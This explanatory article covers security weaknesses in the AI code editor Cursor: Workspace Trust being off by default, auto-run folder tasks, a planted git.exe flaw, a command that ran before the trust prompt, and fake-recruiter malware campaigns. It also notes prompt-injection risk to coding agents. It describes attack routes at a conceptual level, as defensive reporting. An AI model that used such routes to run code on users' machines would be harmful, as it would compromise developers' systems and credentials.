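Running tasks when a folder is opened has legitimate uses. In October 2025 a Cursor user complained in the forum thread *runOn folderOpen tasks are not executed on startup* that these tasks didn't run when Cursor automatically reopened a folder at startup. Cursor replied that the task system it inherits from VS Code has some timing quirks. But if Cursor is already running when the user opens a folder, the task runs with the user's permissions and without a prompt.

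### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

Someone raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023. The maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default in Cursor and that users could turn it on. The security firm Imperva came across this exchange in 2024, after finding the problem independently.

Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* demonstrated an attack that uses an editor setting instead of a task. The setting specifies which program checks PHP code for errors. Imperva edited a project's settings file so that the setting pointed to a script inside the project, and Cursor ran the script as soon as the user viewed a PHP file. VS Code ignores that setting in folders the user hasn't trusted. Imperva wrote to Cursor and had received no answer when it published.

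Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) followed on 10 September 2025 with a demonstration that used a task set to run when a folder is opened. Oasis advised users to turn on Workspace Trust, to consider turning off automatic tasks, and to open unknown repositories in a disposable environment such as a virtual machine. Cursor told Oasis that it would publish new guidance on Workspace Trust. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) pointed out that Cursor didn't mention changing the default.

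Cursor's documentation shows no change to this default since then. The September 2026 copy of *Agent Security* still lists Workspace Trust as "disabled by default", and aggregator sites that report otherwise are wrong. That copy predates the rewritten program that SpaceX released as Grok Build, so it doesn't establish whether the new program has the same default.

### Cursor's case, and the case for a safer default

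Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default mainly because restricted mode disables the agent, which is the main reason people use Cursor instead of VS Code. A developer who opens a project to ask the agent about it would have to grant trust before doing anything useful, and would probably soon be clicking "yes" without reading. Cursor's command-line agent does ask about trust, and in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)* a user who works across many folders requested a way to skip the question.

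Users can still turn on Workspace Trust with one line in their settings, and employers can enforce it on every company computer. Cursor recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. This is sound advice, because such an editor doesn't have tasks or project settings that start programs.

Cursor also could not easily fix restricted mode by leaving the agent on. VS Code deliberately disables agents in untrusted folders because any file there might contain a prompt injection.

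The researchers reply that a default mostly affects people who have never heard of the setting. Imperva noted that developers very often download an open-source project and open it just to look around. Opening it is how they find out whether to trust it. The advice to use another editor helps only those who already know that opening a folder can run code, and even they may want the agent most when the code is unfamiliar.

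Cursor's argument also doesn't justify letting tasks run automatically when a folder is opened. Losing the agent is a good reason not to restrict every new folder, but Cursor could block these tasks without affecting the agent, because VS Code has a separate setting for them. According to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), Microsoft changed that setting to "off" by default, even though VS Code already had Workspace Trust. Users who rely on such tasks can turn them back on.

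The VS Code developer who announced that change, known on GitHub as Tyriar, has some sympathy with Cursor's view of responsibility. In comments quoted by Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026), he wrote that "it's really on the user" not to dismiss a large security warning and claim to trust things they don't. He also cautioned that trusting a folder enables more than tasks, since extensions can do almost anything. But his argument depends on the user having seen a warning, which Cursor doesn't show by default.

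Cursor may have picked up the safer task setting from VS Code since then. In March 2026 it was still built on a VS Code version older than the one that introduced the setting. Details a user posted in *Agent completely ignores automationProfile* show Cursor 2.6.11 built on VS Code 1.105.1. If a later build adopted the setting, Oasis's demonstration would fail there by default. Imperva's demonstration doesn't use tasks, so the setting wouldn't stop it.

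Other companies restrict untrusted folders more than Cursor does, but not completely. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes how IBM's coding tool, Bob, keeps its agent available in untrusted folders but asks before every tool runs, ignores the project's settings file and doesn't connect to the project's MCP servers. These limits stop the folder from running things by itself, but they don't remove the risk of prompt injection. The rival editor Zed went further by opening projects in restricted mode by default, after the security firm Mindgard reported that a project's settings file could run code. Zed (2025) dates the release with this change to 17 December 2025.

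### Fake job interviews

Attackers were already using folder-open tasks when Oasis published its warning. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview Malware Weaponizes Microsoft VSCode Tasks* traced the earliest malicious repository of this kind to April 2025 and found that heavy use began that November. The repositories belong to Contagious Interview, a campaign that researchers attribute to North Korea.

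The attacker poses as a recruiter, often for a cryptocurrency or AI company, and sends the developer a repository as a technical test. Xhaflaire (2026) reported in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* that VS Code then asks whether the developer trusts the repository's authors and, if the developer agrees, a task in the repository downloads a backdoor, a program through which the attacker can run further commands. OpenSourceMalware added that the task runs again every time the developer opens the project, without a second prompt.

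In March, Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) confirmed that such attacks had recently reached Microsoft customers. The intruders searched the machines for passwords, cloud credentials, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Not all their targets are naive. Alcaraz and Solanki (2026) recounted in *Contagious Interview* how a fake recruiter approached Alcaraz, who is a security researcher.

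Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that a scan of public code-hosting sites in late March 2026 found 392 task files that downloaded malware and another 131 that launched malware disguised as a font or an image. File browsers usually hide the folder that contains these files, so a victim may unknowingly publish it with their own work and spread the files to others.

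The same attackers also used their access to victims' machines to add malicious code to the victims' projects. Trend Micro found such code in more than 750 repositories. Some of these belonged to the attackers, so the figure isn't a count of victims. But its scan didn't cover private repositories or any that their owners had already cleaned, and Trend Micro thinks the true extent is larger.

The victims in these reports used VS Code and clicked to trust the folder. None of the reports describes an infection that depended on Cursor's default, but Microsoft advises defenders to watch for either VS Code or Cursor starting a command shell that then downloads a script. A copy of Cursor that still runs folder-open tasks automatically does so without the click that VS Code requires.

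This evidence partly supports Cursor's doubts about prompts, since these people were infected despite seeing one. But reports of infections feature the developers who clicked "yes", and nobody has counted those who declined. A fake recruiter also has a plausible reason to press the victim to continue. Someone who only wants to look at an unfamiliar project has less reason to grant trust, so a prompt would probably help them more.

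### Mindgard and the planted git.exe

Cursor's view of responsibility became much more contentious in July 2026, when Mindgard published a flaw it had reported seven months earlier. Cursor regularly runs Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the folder the user had opened. If that folder contained a program named git.exe, Cursor could run it instead of the real Git.

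Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator placed in a project. Calculator windows appeared when Cursor opened the project, and more kept appearing while the project stayed open. The attack didn't need a task file, a prompt injection or a click inside the editor.

According to Mindgard, it emailed Cursor on 15 December 2025. Cursor had promised a reply within five business days but didn't respond until 15 January, two days after Mindgard asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact. Cursor's head of security explained that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard to report the flaw through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. HackerOne closed the report as out of scope the next day, reopened it the same day after reproducing the problem, and sent the details to Cursor on 20 January. Mindgard asked for updates through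 February, March and April, but Cursor did not answer, and Mindgard published on 14 July.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor defended its decision to treat the report as out of scope. Under what Cursor calls a shared responsibility model, customers decide which repositories, prompts, outside content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring in, and Cursor supplies controls to manage them. Flaws that depend on malicious material already being present generally fall outside its bug bounty. Cursor recommended Workspace Trust for customers who expect to handle malicious repositories. It also argued that the practical risk was limited, because the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with that exact name in the project's top folder. It accepted responsibility for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

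The flaw affects only Windows. The file name is hardly an obstacle, because the attacker chooses it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8.

Shared responsibility is a reasonable principle for choices that customers knowingly make. For example, a company that connects an MCP server should think about who can write to the service behind it. The principle is much less convincing for git.exe, because the customer chose to open a folder and had no reason to expect Cursor to look there for a copy of Git. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* similarly argued that software should enforce this boundary itself. Taken literally, Cursor's principle would also have excluded CurXecute and MCPoison as vulnerabilities, yet Cursor published advisories for both.

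Cursor fixed the flaw by having the editor locate the real Git and refuse any copy inside the open folder. This fix doesn't sacrifice convenience either, since it removes no feature that users wanted. In an August update to its statement, Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

### Users ask for an advisory

Customers could not easily confirm that the flaw was fixed. One whose security team had paused the use of Cursor raised this in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum. The customer wrote that press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson saying the company had "addressed" the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Cursor's own site had no advisory or release note to confirm it. An employee linked to Cursor's statement, which at that point recommended Workspace Trust and didn't mention a fix.

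The customer then asked whether the search for Git had changed or whether Workspace Trust was the only remedy. In their tests, a recent build no longer ran the planted file even with Workspace Trust off. Cursor later confirmed on the thread that the search had changed. It called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback" and said it would work on it.

A formal advisory would have answered these questions. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), cites an advisory from the security company VulnCheck and none from Cursor. In October 2025, Cursor promised in its documentation to publish the results of vulnerability reports as advisories on GitHub. The September 2026 copy of the documentation keeps only the promise to email users about critical incidents, and Cursor decides which incidents are critical.

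### A command that ran before the trust question

Cursor soon handled another report similarly, though this time it fixed the flaw quickly. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold found the flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent can work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, to avoid disturbing the developer's copy. To prepare the worktree, the agent ran a setup command from a file in the repository before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

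Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released a build that runs the setup command only after the trust prompt. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that the victim has to copy or open an attacker's repository and that the report hadn't shown a way around Workspace Trust.

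Manifold answered that copying repositories is what the product is for. CVE-2025-64109, an earlier flaw in the same command-line tool, also depended on the user copying a repository, and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability. Cursor's other reason is hard to reconcile with its fix. If a command runs before the user answers the trust question, the answer can't stop it, and Cursor evidently thought the order worth changing. Closing the report this way harms people who still run an older build, because the fix isn't in Cursor's July release notes and they are unlikely to hear about it.

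Cursor's competitors had similar security flaws in 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code mcp.json Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw that could let an attacker run code when a VS Code user opened a malicious project. Microsoft released an update to fix it. In July, Infosecurity Magazine reported a flaw named GhostApproval in six major AI coding assistants.
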